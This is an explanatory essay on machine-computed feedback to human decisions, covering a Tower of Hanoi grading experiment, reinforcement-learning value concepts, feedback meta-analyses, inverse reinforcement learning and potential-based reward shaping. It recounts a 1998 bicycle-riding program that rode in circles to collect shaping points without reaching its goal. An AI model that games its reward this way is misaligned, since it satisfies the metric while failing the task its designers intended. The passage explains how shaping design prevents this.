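# AI-Derived Feedback and Human Decisions: When Machine Teaching Improves Judgement and When It Distorts It

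## What is AI-derived feedback, and what would count as improving a decision?

AI-derived feedback is an evaluation of a person's choice or reasoning that an AI system computes and shows to that person. It can be points, a verdict, a warning or a written comment. The system first finds a good strategy for a task, by search or by trial and error, and its designers then use the result to grade what people do.

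In *Fostering Human Learning in Sequential Decision-Making*, Gupta, Biswas and Srivastava (2023) used the Tower of Hanoi as a simple case of AI-derived feedback. The player moves discs of different sizes between three pegs to reach a required arrangement, moving one disc at a time and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Four discs allow 81 arrangements. A program had scored each arrangement, giving higher scores to those that were fewer moves from the target. After each move the player saw "good move +2" if the score had gone up and "bad move −2" if it had gone down. The researchers concede that an ordinary search for the shortest path would have worked as well for so small a puzzle. No such search is possible in chess, so the grades have to come from a more powerful system.

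Advice comes before the choice and names an option, such as moving the smallest disc to the right-hand peg. A finished answer completes the task, here by listing every move. With feedback, the player has to choose a move first and only then learns how good it was. In small tasks, feedback can reveal almost as much as advice. Every arrangement of the discs allows only two or three moves, so a player who sees "bad move" and takes the move back has at most two others to try, which is close to having the answer. A chess player with thirty legal moves learns much less from being told "bad move".

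People often train machines with grades because they lack the correct answers. A university course text from Gureckis Lab explains that correct answers require an "oracle", a source that has the right response for most situations, while an evaluation is usually easier to compute. A robot that tidies a room can earn points for each object it puts away, even if nobody has written down the best sequence of movements. The Tower of Hanoi program, by contrast, already has the answer, and its designers withhold it so that the player has to look for it. That makes some sense. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system that completes or explains a task has not necessarily improved the user's understanding.

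### Reward, value and Q-value

The grades use a few ideas from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Suppose a freelance translator is planning the next three weeks. Each week she can either work or take a one-week course in legal translation, which costs 100 euros. She earns 200 euros a week before taking the course and 450 after.

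Her *state* is her current situation, meaning which week it is and whether she has done the course. Her *action* is what she does that week, and the *reward* is the money she gains or loses in that week alone. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "always work". The *value* of a state is the total reward she can expect from that state onward if she follows a given policy. The *Q-value* of an action is the total reward she can expect if she takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards.

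We can find the best policy by working backwards. In week three, the course is a pure loss because no weeks remain in which to use it. In week two, working brings 200 + 200 = 400, and the course brings −100 + 450 = 350. In week one, working brings 200 now and 400 later, a total of 600, and the course brings −100 now and 900 later, a total of 800.

| Situation | Reward for working | Q-value of working | Reward for the course | Q-value of the course |
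|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, no course yet | 200 | 600 | −100 | 800 |
| Week 2, no course yet | 200 | 400 | −100 | 350 |
| Week 3, no course yet | 200 | 200 | −100 | −100 |

The course has a lower immediate reward than working in every week, but its Q-value is higher in week one and lower after that. A program that graded her by rewards would show "−100" for the course, while one that graded her by Q-values would show that working in week one leaves her 200 short of the best she could do.

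For a task without chance events, the general rule is Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′), where s is the state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next state. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. In the table it is 1. For a task with chance events, Q(s, a) is the average of this sum over the possible outcomes.

A Q-value also depends on what the person is assumed to do afterwards. If the translator took the course and then went back to ordinary jobs at 200 a week, she would earn 300 in all, compared with 600 if she worked throughout. So a grade that assumes the best policy measures how good a move is for somebody who plays perfectly from then on. A beginner who will make mistakes later may be better off with a move that the program grades lower.

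The "+2" and "−2" in the puzzle are *pseudo-rewards*, points that a designer adds to a task's real rewards to guide the learner. A careless designer can make a bad plan score higher than a good one, but a method called potential-based shaping avoids this.

### Who is grading whom

Most of this mathematics was developed for machines, and some of it for machines that people evaluate. In the TAMER framework (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a person evaluates what an artificial agent does, and the agent incorporates the evaluations into its policy. Gupta and colleagues used the same equations to describe the reverse case, in which a machine evaluates a person.

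They wrote H(s, a) for the grade and considered how it might enter the person's calculations. The person might not use it directly at all. The person might treat it as a correction to the immediate reward, r′ = r + kH, where k is the weight given to the grade, or to their long-run estimate, Q′ = Q + kH. Or the person might drop that estimate and go by the grade alone, Q′ = kH. The last formula describes complete *deference*, which means choosing what the machine favours because the machine favours it, without using anything learned from one's own play.

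The equations fit both directions, but they leave out where the goal comes from. The designer's reward signal defines a machine's goal, and the machine has no other goal that the signal could conflict with. A person already has goals before receiving any feedback. Suppose the translator's rent is due soon, and she values each week's money at half as much as the previous week's, so her γ is 0.5. Working in week one is then worth 200 + 100 + 50 = 350 to her, and the course is worth −100 + 225 + 112.50 = 237.50, so she should work. A program with γ set to 1 would do its arithmetic correctly and still mark that choice as an error.

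She can't find this out from a bare "−2", which looks the same whether she has miscalculated or the program has assumed the wrong goal. Mirsky and colleagues describe a similar problem when a person corrects a machine: the correction may concern one action, a mistaken guess about the goal, a general preference or the limits of acceptable help, and the machine should distinguish between them.

### Three tests of improvement

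The easiest test is whether people choose better while they are getting feedback. A stricter test is how well they choose once the feedback is removed, on the same task or a harder one. The Tower of Hanoi players, for example, moved on to five discs without feedback. The third test is whether people get closer to their own goals.

A signal can pass the first of these and fail the others. Imagine a trainee taxi driver whose car chimes after every turn that shortens the remaining journey time and buzzes after every turn that lengthens it. When she hears the buzz, she doubles back and tries the next street. Her journeys are soon faster than other trainees'. Then the device breaks, and she drives like a beginner because she had relied on the buzzer and never learned the streets. She had also hoped to build up regular customers among elderly passengers who like a smooth ride, but the device measured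 only journey time and had been sending her over speed bumps.

If she had learned the fast routes by heart, she would have passed the second test, but this would have made the third failure worse, because the habit would have stayed with her after the device was gone.

Mirsky and colleagues warn that success on the immediate task can conceal lasting misconceptions, too much dependence, or a failure to carry the learning over to other tasks. They want evaluations to measure whether knowledge and skills persist beyond the assisted interaction.

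The third test is the hardest to run, and many laboratory studies avoid it by giving participants a goal. Gupta and colleagues, for example, asked participants to get the highest score they could and offered a bonus for performance. If participants accept that goal, a better score is success by their own goals. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to find out what the person wants, and that person may not have decided.

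### Feedback can make people worse

Feedback can make performance worse, and psychologists had evidence of this long before AI systems began giving grades. In 1996 Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi published *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) that covered 607 effects and 23,663 observations. On average, feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with feedback does better than about 66 per cent of people without it. But more than a third of the interventions lowered performance, and neither sampling error nor the difference between praise and criticism explained this.

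*Feedback Interventions*, a short follow-up article by Kluger and DeNisi, discusses a mechanical teaching machine from before the computer age that showed students immediately whether their multiple-choice answers were correct. Its developer, Sidney Pressey, reported that it helped learning in most cases but hurt it in some, including Russian vocabulary. An influential 1956 review reported the benefits but not the harms. It also treated people's liking for feedback as evidence that feedback works, which confuses wanting to hear a grade with wanting to improve.

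Kluger and DeNisi's explanation is based on attention. People compare feedback with some standard and try to close the gap, but they can attend to only a few gaps at a time, and feedback changes which ones they attend to. Feedback tends to help when it draws attention to the task, but when it draws attention to the self, as both praise and harsh criticism do, it takes mental effort away from the task. The damage should be greatest on hard and unfamiliar tasks, so the people who most need feedback may gain least from it. Kluger and DeNisi recommend tying feedback to goals set beforehand, because without clear goals the recipient may pursue something the giver never intended.

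Later work in education is more encouraging. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) pooled 994 effects from 435 studies and found an average of 0.48 standard deviations after excluding extreme values, though 17 per cent of the effects were negative. The size of the effect depended heavily on what the feedback contained. Simple reward or punishment averaged 0.24, and feedback that marked answers right or wrong and supplied the correct one averaged 0.46. Feedback that also helped students monitor how they were working averaged 0.99, but that figure rests on only 42 effects. A bare "bad move −2" carries less information than a correction, so its effect is probably closer to the lower figures. Whether a person or a computer delivers the feedback may matter less than its content. *Can human-machine feedback in a smart learning environment enhance learners' learning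 performance?*, a meta-analysis of machine feedback, found an average of 0.46.

Behaviour can change under feedback for reasons other than learning. *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences* (Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues, 2026) reports seven experiments with 540 people. In most of them, participants chose repeatedly between a sure number of points and a gamble with displayed odds, such as a 50 per cent chance of 60 points and otherwise nothing. They saw how the gamble turned out in some blocks of ten choices but not in others. This is outcome feedback, which shows a reward determined by luck and contains no judgement of whether the choice was good.

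Seeing outcomes made people gamble more, both when the gamble was the better bet on average and when it was the worse one, so their choices did not improve overall. In an older dataset of 446 people that the team reanalysed, risky choices rose from 38 to 42 per cent with feedback, and the share of best choices went from 66 to 65 per cent.

The timing of the extra risk-taking is evidence against learning. When the experimenters announced at the start of a block that outcomes would be shown, people took more risks from the first choice, before they had seen any results. Later choices did not look like learning either. After a gamble had paid off, people were less likely to choose it again, as if they expected a loss to follow a win. Nasioulas and colleagues attribute the extra risk-taking to attitudes: curiosity about the gamble when only the chosen option's result was shown, and fear of regret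 when both results were.

These participants had little to learn because they could already see the odds. A puzzle player who does not know the solution has much more to learn, and a grade based on long-run value provides information that a lucky or unlucky draw does not. The experiments therefore give no reason to expect that graded moves will fail to teach. They do show that merely expecting feedback can change what people choose. Anyone testing a machine's grades can easily check for this by looking at the first choice, before any grade has appeared.

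## Does a machine's verdict on each move help people learn?

The Tower of Hanoi experiment is one of the few direct tests of this question. Most studies of people making decisions with an AI system give them little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 such studies, of which only six gave participants feedback on outcomes. Gupta and colleagues graded every move, compared the results with those of an ungraded group, and then took the grades away. They graded only the moves; grading the planning behind them would have been metacognitive feedback.

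### The puzzle and the five groups

Each player started with four discs on the first peg and had to reach a randomly chosen target arrangement. In every target, the largest disc was on one of the other two pegs. So the player had to gather the three smaller discs on the remaining peg, which takes at least seven moves, then move the largest disc, and then put the smaller ones in place. The shortest solution took 8 to 15 moves, depending on the target. Players could use up to one and a half times that number, rounded up, so a puzzle that could be solved in 11 moves had a limit of 17.

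To produce the grades, the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 for the target arrangement and 0 for every other. The program then worked backwards from the target to compute the value of each arrangement. For example, if the target is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, an arrangement one move away is worth 0.9, two moves away 0.81 and three moves away 0.73. A move that raised the value earned "+2" and a move that lowered it earned "−2", whatever the size of the change.

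The researchers recruited 238 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded 78 who had met the puzzle before. They put 20 people in each of five groups and used the other 60 for a later analysis. Everyone attempted ten puzzles with four discs and then five ungraded puzzles with five discs, which allow 243 arrangements instead of 81. Participants earned 6 dollars plus up to 4 more for performance.

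| Group | Help during training | Four-disc puzzles solved | Five-disc puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | None | 58% | 28% |
| Numeric feedback | A grade after every move | 91.5% | 41% |
| Optional feedback | A grade on the last move, on request, for 1 point | 62% | 35% |
| Sub-goal | An intermediate arrangement to reach first | 52.5% | 22% |
| Sub-goal with numeric feedback | The intermediate arrangement and a grade after every move | 94% | 54% |

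The groups differed mainly in whether people solved a puzzle. Among solved puzzles, the typical number of wasted moves was similar in every group. People who received grades also got better from one attempt to the next, while those without feedback showed no consistent improvement over ten puzzles.

### How much of the training result is learning?

The jump from 58 to 91.5 per cent probably overstates how much the grades help people learn, because a player can use them to solve every four-disc puzzle with almost no planning. In a shortest solution, the smallest disc moves every other turn, and on the turns between, only one legal move leaves it where it is. The only real decision is therefore which of two pegs to move the smallest disc to.

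A player who picks the wrong peg is as far from the target as before. The program evidently marked such moves as bad, since a screenshot of the game shows "Bad Move: −2" after a first move, and the first move always involves the smallest disc. The player can then shift the disc to the other peg, which takes one extra move. An 11-move puzzle has six of these decisions and six spare moves, so somebody who guessed wrong every time would still finish on move 17. The same is true of every other puzzle length: the spare moves cover all the wrong guesses.

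Nobody knows how many people played like this. But the training scores don't distinguish such a player from one who understood the puzzle, so the evidence for learning has to come from the five-disc puzzles. The gains there were smaller, at 13 percentage points for numeric feedback and 26 for numeric feedback with a sub-goal. Even the best group failed on 46 per cent of its attempts.

### Why choice and sub-goals did little

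People in the optional group seldom asked for a grade. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the penalty, but it was small. Each request lost a player 1 point and each saved move earned 10, so asking raised the score if more than one request in ten saved a move. Players may have weighed a certain small loss more heavily than an uncertain gain. They also had no reason to ask unless they suspected a mistake, and beginners often don't suspect one.

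In online lessons where a language model wrote comments on learners' answers, *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) found that the benefit also depended on whether learners chose to use the feedback. Such comparisons need care because the students who choose to read feedback may be the keener ones. The Tower of Hanoi comparison avoids this problem because the numeric group saw the grades whether they wanted them or not.

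The sub-goal was the position in which the three smaller discs are on one peg and the largest is free to move. It was a sensible hint because every efficient solution passes through that position. Yet the sub-goal group did slightly worse than the group with no help. Gupta and colleagues suggest that having two targets at once confused people. A simpler reason is also that reaching the sub-goal itself takes seven moves, and the hint doesn't help a player who can't plan that far ahead with any of them.

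In a loose parallel, *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (2026) randomly assigned 199 people to one of two kinds of AI feedback. One kind gave encouragement and hints before the correct answer, while the other explained directly. People who got hints first were more engaged and came away with a better impression, but learned significantly less.

The sub-goal may have been more useful when combined with grades, since that group did best on both tasks. But Gupta and colleagues compared the combination only with no feedback, not with numeric feedback alone. The difference between 54 and 41 per cent would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance even if all the attempts were independent.

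### The significance tests

They were almost certainly not independent. Gupta and colleagues used t-tests and reported p-values, which give the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the feedback had no effect. In training, the p-value was 1.6 × 10⁻¹² for numeric feedback and 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ for numeric feedback with a sub-goal. On the five-disc puzzles, the p-values were 0.039 and 0.0007, respectively.

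The paper gives no sample sizes for these tests, but the tiny p-values are consistent with a comparison of 200 attempts with 200 attempts. If the tests had compared 20 people with 20 people, the two groups would have had to differ by more than three standard deviations to produce a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻¹². So the tests seem to have treated each person's ten attempts as if they came from ten different people.

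Someone who understands the puzzle will probably solve most of the five-disc versions, and someone who doesn't will fail most of them, so five attempts by one person provide less information than one attempt by each of five people. The standard correction multiplies the variance of a group's average by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per person and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between people. If ρ were 0.3, the p-value for numeric feedback on five discs would rise from 0.039 to about 0.17, and the p-value for numeric feedback with a sub-goal would rise from 0.0007 to between 0.02 and 0.03. The p-value for the training result would stay below 0.05 even if every person's ten attempts had come out alike.

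The table gives another reason for caution about numeric feedback alone. The three groups without regular grades, who had little or no useful help, solved 22, 28 and 35 per cent of the five-disc puzzles. That 13-point spread is as large as the advantage of numeric feedback over none.

The evidence is firmer when the groups are pooled. The 40 people who had regular grades solved 47.5 per cent of the five-disc puzzles, and the other 60 solved about 28 per cent. With ρ at 0.3, the p-value for that gap is still below 0.01. Nobody planned this comparison in advance, but it makes it likely that people learned something from the grades that they could use minutes later without grades.

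### Inferring what the players were after

Success rates don't show how people used the grades, so Gupta and colleagues turned to inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring the rewards that would explain someone's behaviour. If a driver regularly takes a longer road with fewer left turns, a researcher might infer that left turns have a negative reward for that driver.

The method has to cope with mistakes, and with the fact that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. If every reward were zero, for instance, every route would be optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues dealt with both problems in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) by making the probability of a route grow exponentially with its total reward. A route worth one unit more is about 2.7 times as likely, and routes with equal rewards are equally likely. "Maximum entropy" means choosing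 the probability distribution that matches what people did on average and assumes as little else as possible.

For the puzzle, the calculation goes like this:

1. Give each arrangement of discs a trial reward r(s).
2. Compute Q(s, a) = r(s) + γV(s′) for every move, where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the moves available in s. This V is a softened maximum, close to the Q-value of the best move when one move is much better than the others.
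3. Turn the Q-values into probabilities with P(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). If two moves have Q-values of 2 and 1, the player picks the better one about 73 per cent of the time.
4. Compare how often these probabilities would bring a player to each arrangement with how often real players went there. Raise the reward where people went more often than predicted and lower it where they went less often.
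5. Repeat until the two match.

Gupta and colleagues added a penalty on large rewards, which pushes unimportant ones to zero. They used only the last five training puzzles, on the grounds that performance had levelled off by then.

Without feedback, the inferred rewards were spread over much of the puzzle, including the region where the largest disc stands on the wrong peg. They were more concentrated around the target with numeric feedback, and even more so when a sub-goal was added. High rewards also appeared at the arrangements a player passes through to enter the target's region. The researchers conclude that feedback makes learning more structured.

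Much of this pattern reflects the success rate. Gupta and colleagues trace the rewards in the wrong region mainly to failed attempts, and the differences between groups shrink when they exclude those attempts. One difference remains among the solved puzzles, where people with both grades and a sub-goal mostly took the shortest route, while the others sometimes took a detour.

The method also assumes that people plan well for whatever they want, apart from some random error. That is reasonable for the 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers whose routes Ziebart and colleagues analysed, because taxi drivers know their city. Rewards inferred from some of their trips predicted about 79 per cent of the distance on other trips, compared with 72 per cent for a model in which drivers take the fastest route. But a beginner at the Tower of Hanoi may want to reach the target and still end up in the wrong region.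 The calculation then assigns a reward to being in that region, so a lack of skill looks like a strange preference.

Ambiguity between different rewards is less of a problem for these maps than the assumption about planning. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that a single agent's policy cannot fully identify its rewards. But Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove an exception for tasks that have no chance events and whose rewards depend only on the state. In these tasks, the policy determines the rewards up to a constant if the states are linked closely enough by shared predecessors, as they are in the Tower of Hanoi.

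### Four ways to use a grade

Gupta and colleagues then tested the four ways of using a grade H described earlier, estimating its weight k from the data.

| Model | Formula | What the player does with the grade | Estimated numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Q′ = Q | Makes no direct use of it | 8 |
| Added to value | Q′ = Q + kH | Corrects a long-run estimate | 9 |
| Added to reward | r′ = r + kH | Counts it as an immediate gain or loss and plans ahead | 9 |
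| Replaced | Q′ = kH | Drops the long-run estimate and follows the grade | 1 |

The last column is for a version in which only eight key arrangements could carry a reward. The researchers consider this version more realistic than their other one, in which all 81 could. "Replaced" means complete deference, the feared case.

The researchers took 200 training attempts from people who received numeric feedback and divided them into six batches by the position of the target. They scored each model by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which equals p log(n) − 2 log(L), where p is the number of estimated values, n the number of observations and L the probability of the data under the fitted model. A lower BIC is better. A gap of 10 corresponds very roughly to odds of 150 to 1 in favour of the model with the lower BIC, and a gap of 2 to odds of less than 3 to 1.

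In the eight-reward version, "added to value" did best in nearly every comparison. Gupta and colleagues conclude that people treat feedback as a sign of how effective their actions are in the long term. Their table reports BIC per attempt, which makes the gaps look small and hard to judge. Multiplying by the number of attempts gives these leads for "added to value".

| Batch | Attempts | Lead over "ignored" | Lead over "replaced" | Lead over "replaced", counting 8 moves per attempt |
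|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 380 | 1.6 | −15.0 |
| 2 | 34 | 600 | 12.6 | −4.1 |
| 3 | 27 | 439 | 8.4 | −8.3 |
| 4 | 31 | 285 | 17.7 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 612 | 13.4 | −3.2 |
| 6 | 35 | 568 | −1.1 | −17.7 |

The very large lead over "ignored" doesn't prove that anybody used the grades. A player sees a grade only after making a move, but the formula uses that grade to predict whether the player will make the move. If a player understands the puzzle and no longer looks at the grades, she will still make good moves, which have good grades, so the grades will predict her moves very well. Fitting the same models to people without feedback, who solved 58 per cent of their puzzles, would show how much of the lead comes from skill alone, but Gupta and colleagues report fits only for the numeric group.

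"Added to reward" did no better than "ignored", as mathematical results give reason to expect. Gleave and Toyer prove that maximum-entropy choices stay the same when γφ(s′) − φ(s) is added to the rewards, where φ is any score given to each state, s and s′ are the states before and after a move, and γ is the discount factor. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that in a task without chance events, no other kind of change to the rewards has this property. The grades come close to this form. A step away from the target loses 2 points and the step back regains them, so a player who adds up the grades over the whole route gains nothing by changing it.

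The match isn't perfect, because of discounting and because the game marked some neutral moves as bad, but the results look as one would expect from the theorem. A related measure, the Akaike information criterion (AIC), adds a penalty of 2 points for each additional estimated value. "Added to reward" scored worse than "ignored" by about 2 points in all six batches, so the extra number k did not improve the fit. The experiment therefore can't rule out that people treat grades as immediate rewards, because someone who did so and planned ahead would play almost exactly like someone who ignored the grades.

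A short-sighted player is even harder to classify. If she cares only about the next "+2", her γ is 0 and her choices depend on the grade alone, because the reward of the current arrangement is the same whichever move she makes. This is also the formula for "replaced", so a good fit could come from a player who trusts the machine's long-run judgement completely or from one who just enjoys collecting points.

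### Added or replaced?

The comparison between "added to value" and "replaced" matters most for deference, and it is also the closest. In batch 1 "added to value" leads by too little to mean much, and in batch 6 "replaced" is slightly ahead. The other four batches favour "added to value", three of them strongly.

Those leads depend on what counts as one observation. Gupta and colleagues counted attempts, but their probability formula multiplies the probabilities of single moves, and each attempt contains at least eight moves. Counting moves instead raises the BIC penalty for the eight additional numbers in "added to value" by at least 16.6 points. That is enough to make BIC favour "replaced" in five of the six batches (last column of the table), and an average of slightly more than nine moves per attempt would do the same in the sixth. Neither count is clearly right, because moves within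 an attempt depend on each other and so do attempts by the same person.

The AIC avoids this problem because its penalty doesn't depend on the number of observations. It favours "added to value" in all six batches, by 11 to 29 points, so the grades probably don't explain everything people did. But the eight additional numbers can fit any regular habit, such as a tendency to pile discs on the middle peg, and a better fit doesn't show that players were using sound judgement of their own. The two measures disagreed even more when all 81 arrangements could carry rewards, with the BIC favouring "replaced" in every batch and the AIC favouring "added to value" in five.

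The fits also pool different people. If half the players followed the grades blindly and the other half worked out the puzzle, the average could look as if everyone did some of both. Gupta and colleagues suggest a similar possibility, that some people may simply have tried to maximise their feedback and could struggle once it was gone.

Even if the data clearly favoured "added to value", the researchers point out, they would not show whether a grade changes what a player believes about a move or only changes which move she makes. Suppose she slightly prefers moving a disc to the left, and the grade makes her move it to the right. She may now believe that the right-hand move is better, or she may still believe the left-hand move is better and go right only because of the grade. In both cases the probability of a move is proportional to exp(Q + kH), so no amount of data on her graded moves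 could distinguish the two explanations. That would require other designs, such as those used in laboratory studies of advice and value learning.

The difference would show once the grades stopped, because only a changed belief can last without them. Gupta and colleagues had the data for a first test, since the same people went on to play with five discs. They could have estimated k for each person and checked whether those who followed the grades most closely in training solved fewer puzzles afterwards, but they report the five-disc results only by group.

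## How can a machine turn a good plan into points without misleading people?

The Tower of Hanoi program gave a player 2 points for a move towards the target and took 2 away for a move back. Without the penalty, a learner can collect points without reaching the target. When Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal in 1998, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. Klassen (2016) recounts in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the program ended up riding in circles around its starting point, because it earned points on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

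Klassen illustrates the mistake with numbers. Suppose each step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 points for every step forward. A step forward then gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going back and forth gains 1 point every two steps, for ever. If the designer also takes away 3 points for every step back, going back and forth loses 2 points every two steps, as it did before the bonus.

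### Why the points cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general theorem. It covers potential-based shaping, in which a move from state s to state s′ earns γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) points, where Φ(s) is the score the designer gives to state s. Adding these points doesn't change which policies are best, whatever scores the designer picks.

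This is easiest to see when γ is 1. Somebody who goes from A to B to C and back to A collects (Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(C) − Φ(B)) + (Φ(A) − Φ(C)), which is zero. Potential works like height on a hill, where a walker who returns to the start has gone down exactly as far as up.

When γ is below 1, later points count for less, but the intermediate terms still cancel. The first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, discounted once, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which cancels the first move's γΦ(s₁). If this goes on indefinitely, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends only on where the person started. The new Q-value of an action is therefore Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, their order doesn't change.

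Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus can make a worse policy look best in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task. Another kind of bonus may still do no harm in a particular case, but the designer has to check.

Points that don't change the best policy can still change how quickly a learner finds it. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), Wiewiora proved that a reinforcement learner with such points makes the same updates as one without them whose initial estimates include Φ. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about which states are good. A good guess speeds up learning, while a bad one slows it until experience corrects it. The proof is about machines, but people in the experiment described below behaved somewhat similarly.

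### Putting the whole plan into the next number

The best possible guess is the right answer, so suppose the designer sets Φ(s) to V*(s), the value of each state under the best policy. The reward and the points for a move then add up to:

r + γV*(s′) − V*(s)

The first two terms add up to the move's Q-value, assuming the best policy afterwards. V*(s) is the highest Q-value available in s. The best move therefore always scores 0, and every other move gets a negative score equal in size to the long-run reward lost by choosing it. In a task with chance events, this holds on average.

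The translator has three weeks to plan, and her first week is worth 800. Working brings 200 and leads to a situation worth 400, so it scores 200 + 400 − 800 = −200. The course scores −100 + 900 − 800 = 0. If she skipped it, the scores in week two would be 0 for working and −50 for the course. With these scores, someone who never thinks beyond the current week would get every decision right.

Lieder and Griffiths, in *Helping people make better decisions using optimal gamification* (2016), proposed this as a way to set the points in gamification, the use of points, levels and badges outside games. They wanted to counter people's tendency to avoid an immediate loss even when accepting it would pay off later. A machine does the planning and adds the result to the next payoff, so people no longer need to look ahead. Somebody has to solve the task first to give the machine V*.

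### The flight game

Lieder and Griffiths tested the idea with a game in which players fly a plane between six cities. Each city offers two flights, and each flight has a fixed profit or loss. A round starts in a random city and has a one-in-six chance of ending after every flight, so γ is 5/6.

The best loop goes from Smithsville to Jonesville, Williamsville, Bakersville and back to Smithsville. It earns 140 − 30 − 70 − 30 = +10 points over four flights. Another loop, from Jonesville to Clarksville, Smithsville and back to Jonesville, earns −70 − 70 + 140 = 0 points over three. But the best loop includes a flight out of Williamsville that loses 70 points, when the alternative loses only 30.

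One group of players saw the true payoffs. The others saw maps with pseudo-rewards already mixed in, and did not know it:

- The optimal points used V* as the potential.
- The approximate points used a rough potential based on distance from Smithsville, the city with the most profitable flight. Smithsville scored 140, cities one flight away scored 70, and cities two flights away scored 0.
- The flat bonus added 50 points to every flight that brought the plane closer to Smithsville, with no penalty for flying away.

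The researchers then shifted all the numbers on each map by a constant to keep the average payoff the same. The table lists the payoff of the truly better flight first and the other flight's payoff second.

| From | Better flight / other flight | True payoffs | Optimal points | Approximate points | Flat bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smithsville | Jonesville / Brownsville | 140 / 30 | 2 / −76 | 8 / −102 | 119 / 9 |
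| Jonesville | Williamsville / Clarksville | −30 / −70 | 2 / −5 | −22 / −4 | −51 / −41 |
| Williamsville | Bakersville / Brownsville | −70 / −30 | 2 / −12 | −4 / −22 | −41 / −51 |
| Bakersville | Smithsville / Williamsville | −30 / 30 | 2 / −42 | 24 / −32 | −1 / 9 |
| Clarksville | Bakersville / Smithsville | −30 / −70 | 2 / 0 | −34 / −16 | −51 / −41 |
| Brownsville | Jonesville / Clarksville | 30 / −30 | 2 / −4 | 38 / 36 | 9 / −1 |

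With optimal points, the better flight always shows +2 (the formula's 0 plus the constant). With the flat bonus, the rival loop overtakes the best one in points per flight, because both loops collect two bonuses but the rival takes three flights instead of four. On the map, the best loop shows 26 points over four flights, or 6.5 per flight, and the rival shows 37 over three, or about 12.3 per flight.

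A flat bonus of 10 points would have kept the loops in the right order, with the best loop earning 30 points over four flights and its rival 20 over three. But a designer would have to work out the loops first to know this, and could then compute proper points instead.

### What the players did

The analysis covered 186 people, with 40 to 50 in each group. Lieder and Griffiths scored everyone by the true payoffs, whatever map they had seen. For comparison, the payoffs also determine the scores of two imaginary players. One always takes the flight with the larger number, and the other plans perfectly using the map they are shown.

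| Map | Always takes the larger number | Plans perfectly | Median of real players |
|---|---|---|---|
| True payoffs | −29.4 | +9.2 | −18.75 |
| Optimal points | +9.2 | +9.2 | +5.00 |
| Approximate points | −6.1 | +9.2 | −5.00 |
| Flat bonus | −45.3 | −6.5 | −21.25 |

*True points per round.*

The theorem applies only to perfect planners, whose scores are in the middle column. They still score +9.2 with either kind of potential-based points, but the flat bonus lowers their score to −6.5. Short-sighted players do well only if the potential is accurate.

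Real players fell between the two or close to them. The optimal points clearly beat every other map, but the typical player in that group may not have made a profit, since the 95 per cent interval for the group's median runs from about −2 to +16. The approximate points helped less. Overall scores with the flat bonus did not differ significantly from those with the true payoffs (p = 0.47).

The flat bonus did make people faster. Their median decision took 1.12 seconds with it, compared with 1.14 with the optimal points and 1.72 with the true payoffs. Anyone who judged the flat bonus by how easy it made the game would have thought it was a success.

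The approximate points improved choices in Smithsville, Williamsville and Bakersville and made them worse in Jonesville, Clarksville and Brownsville. The payoff table explains most of this. In Jonesville and Clarksville, the better flight is worth 40 points more than the worse one under the true payoffs but 18 points less under the approximate ones. In Brownsville, the better flight's lead shrinks from 60 points to 2.

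Even the optimal points made choices in Brownsville slightly worse, because they cut the better option's lead there from 60 points to 6, and people take less care when less is at stake. This did little damage, since the smaller lead reflects what a mistake in Brownsville really loses in the long run, about 6 points.

The difference between the approximate points and the flat bonus became clearer with practice. In Jonesville, both make the worse flight look better. Between the first five rounds and the last five, players with the approximate points got better at choosing there, while players with the flat bonus got worse. This is what we would expect from the theorem. Potential-based points, even approximate ones, leave the best route unchanged, so learners get closer to it with experience. The flat bonus makes a different route score highest, so players moved further from the best route as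 they learned the game.

The p-values for the city-by-city results are probably too small, because the tests appear to have treated individual choices as independent, as in the Tower of Hanoi experiment. The comparisons of overall scores don't have this problem because they used one score per person.

The experiment also has a more basic limit. Players' bonus pay depended on their rank within their own group, apparently by the points on that group's map. They never saw the true payoffs, so a player who followed the rival loop on the flat-bonus map was doing what the game paid for. Players followed altered incentives, for better or worse, and had no goals of their own for the points to conflict with. They also saw the points before choosing, which makes the points closer to advice than to feedback.

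### Stars instead of money

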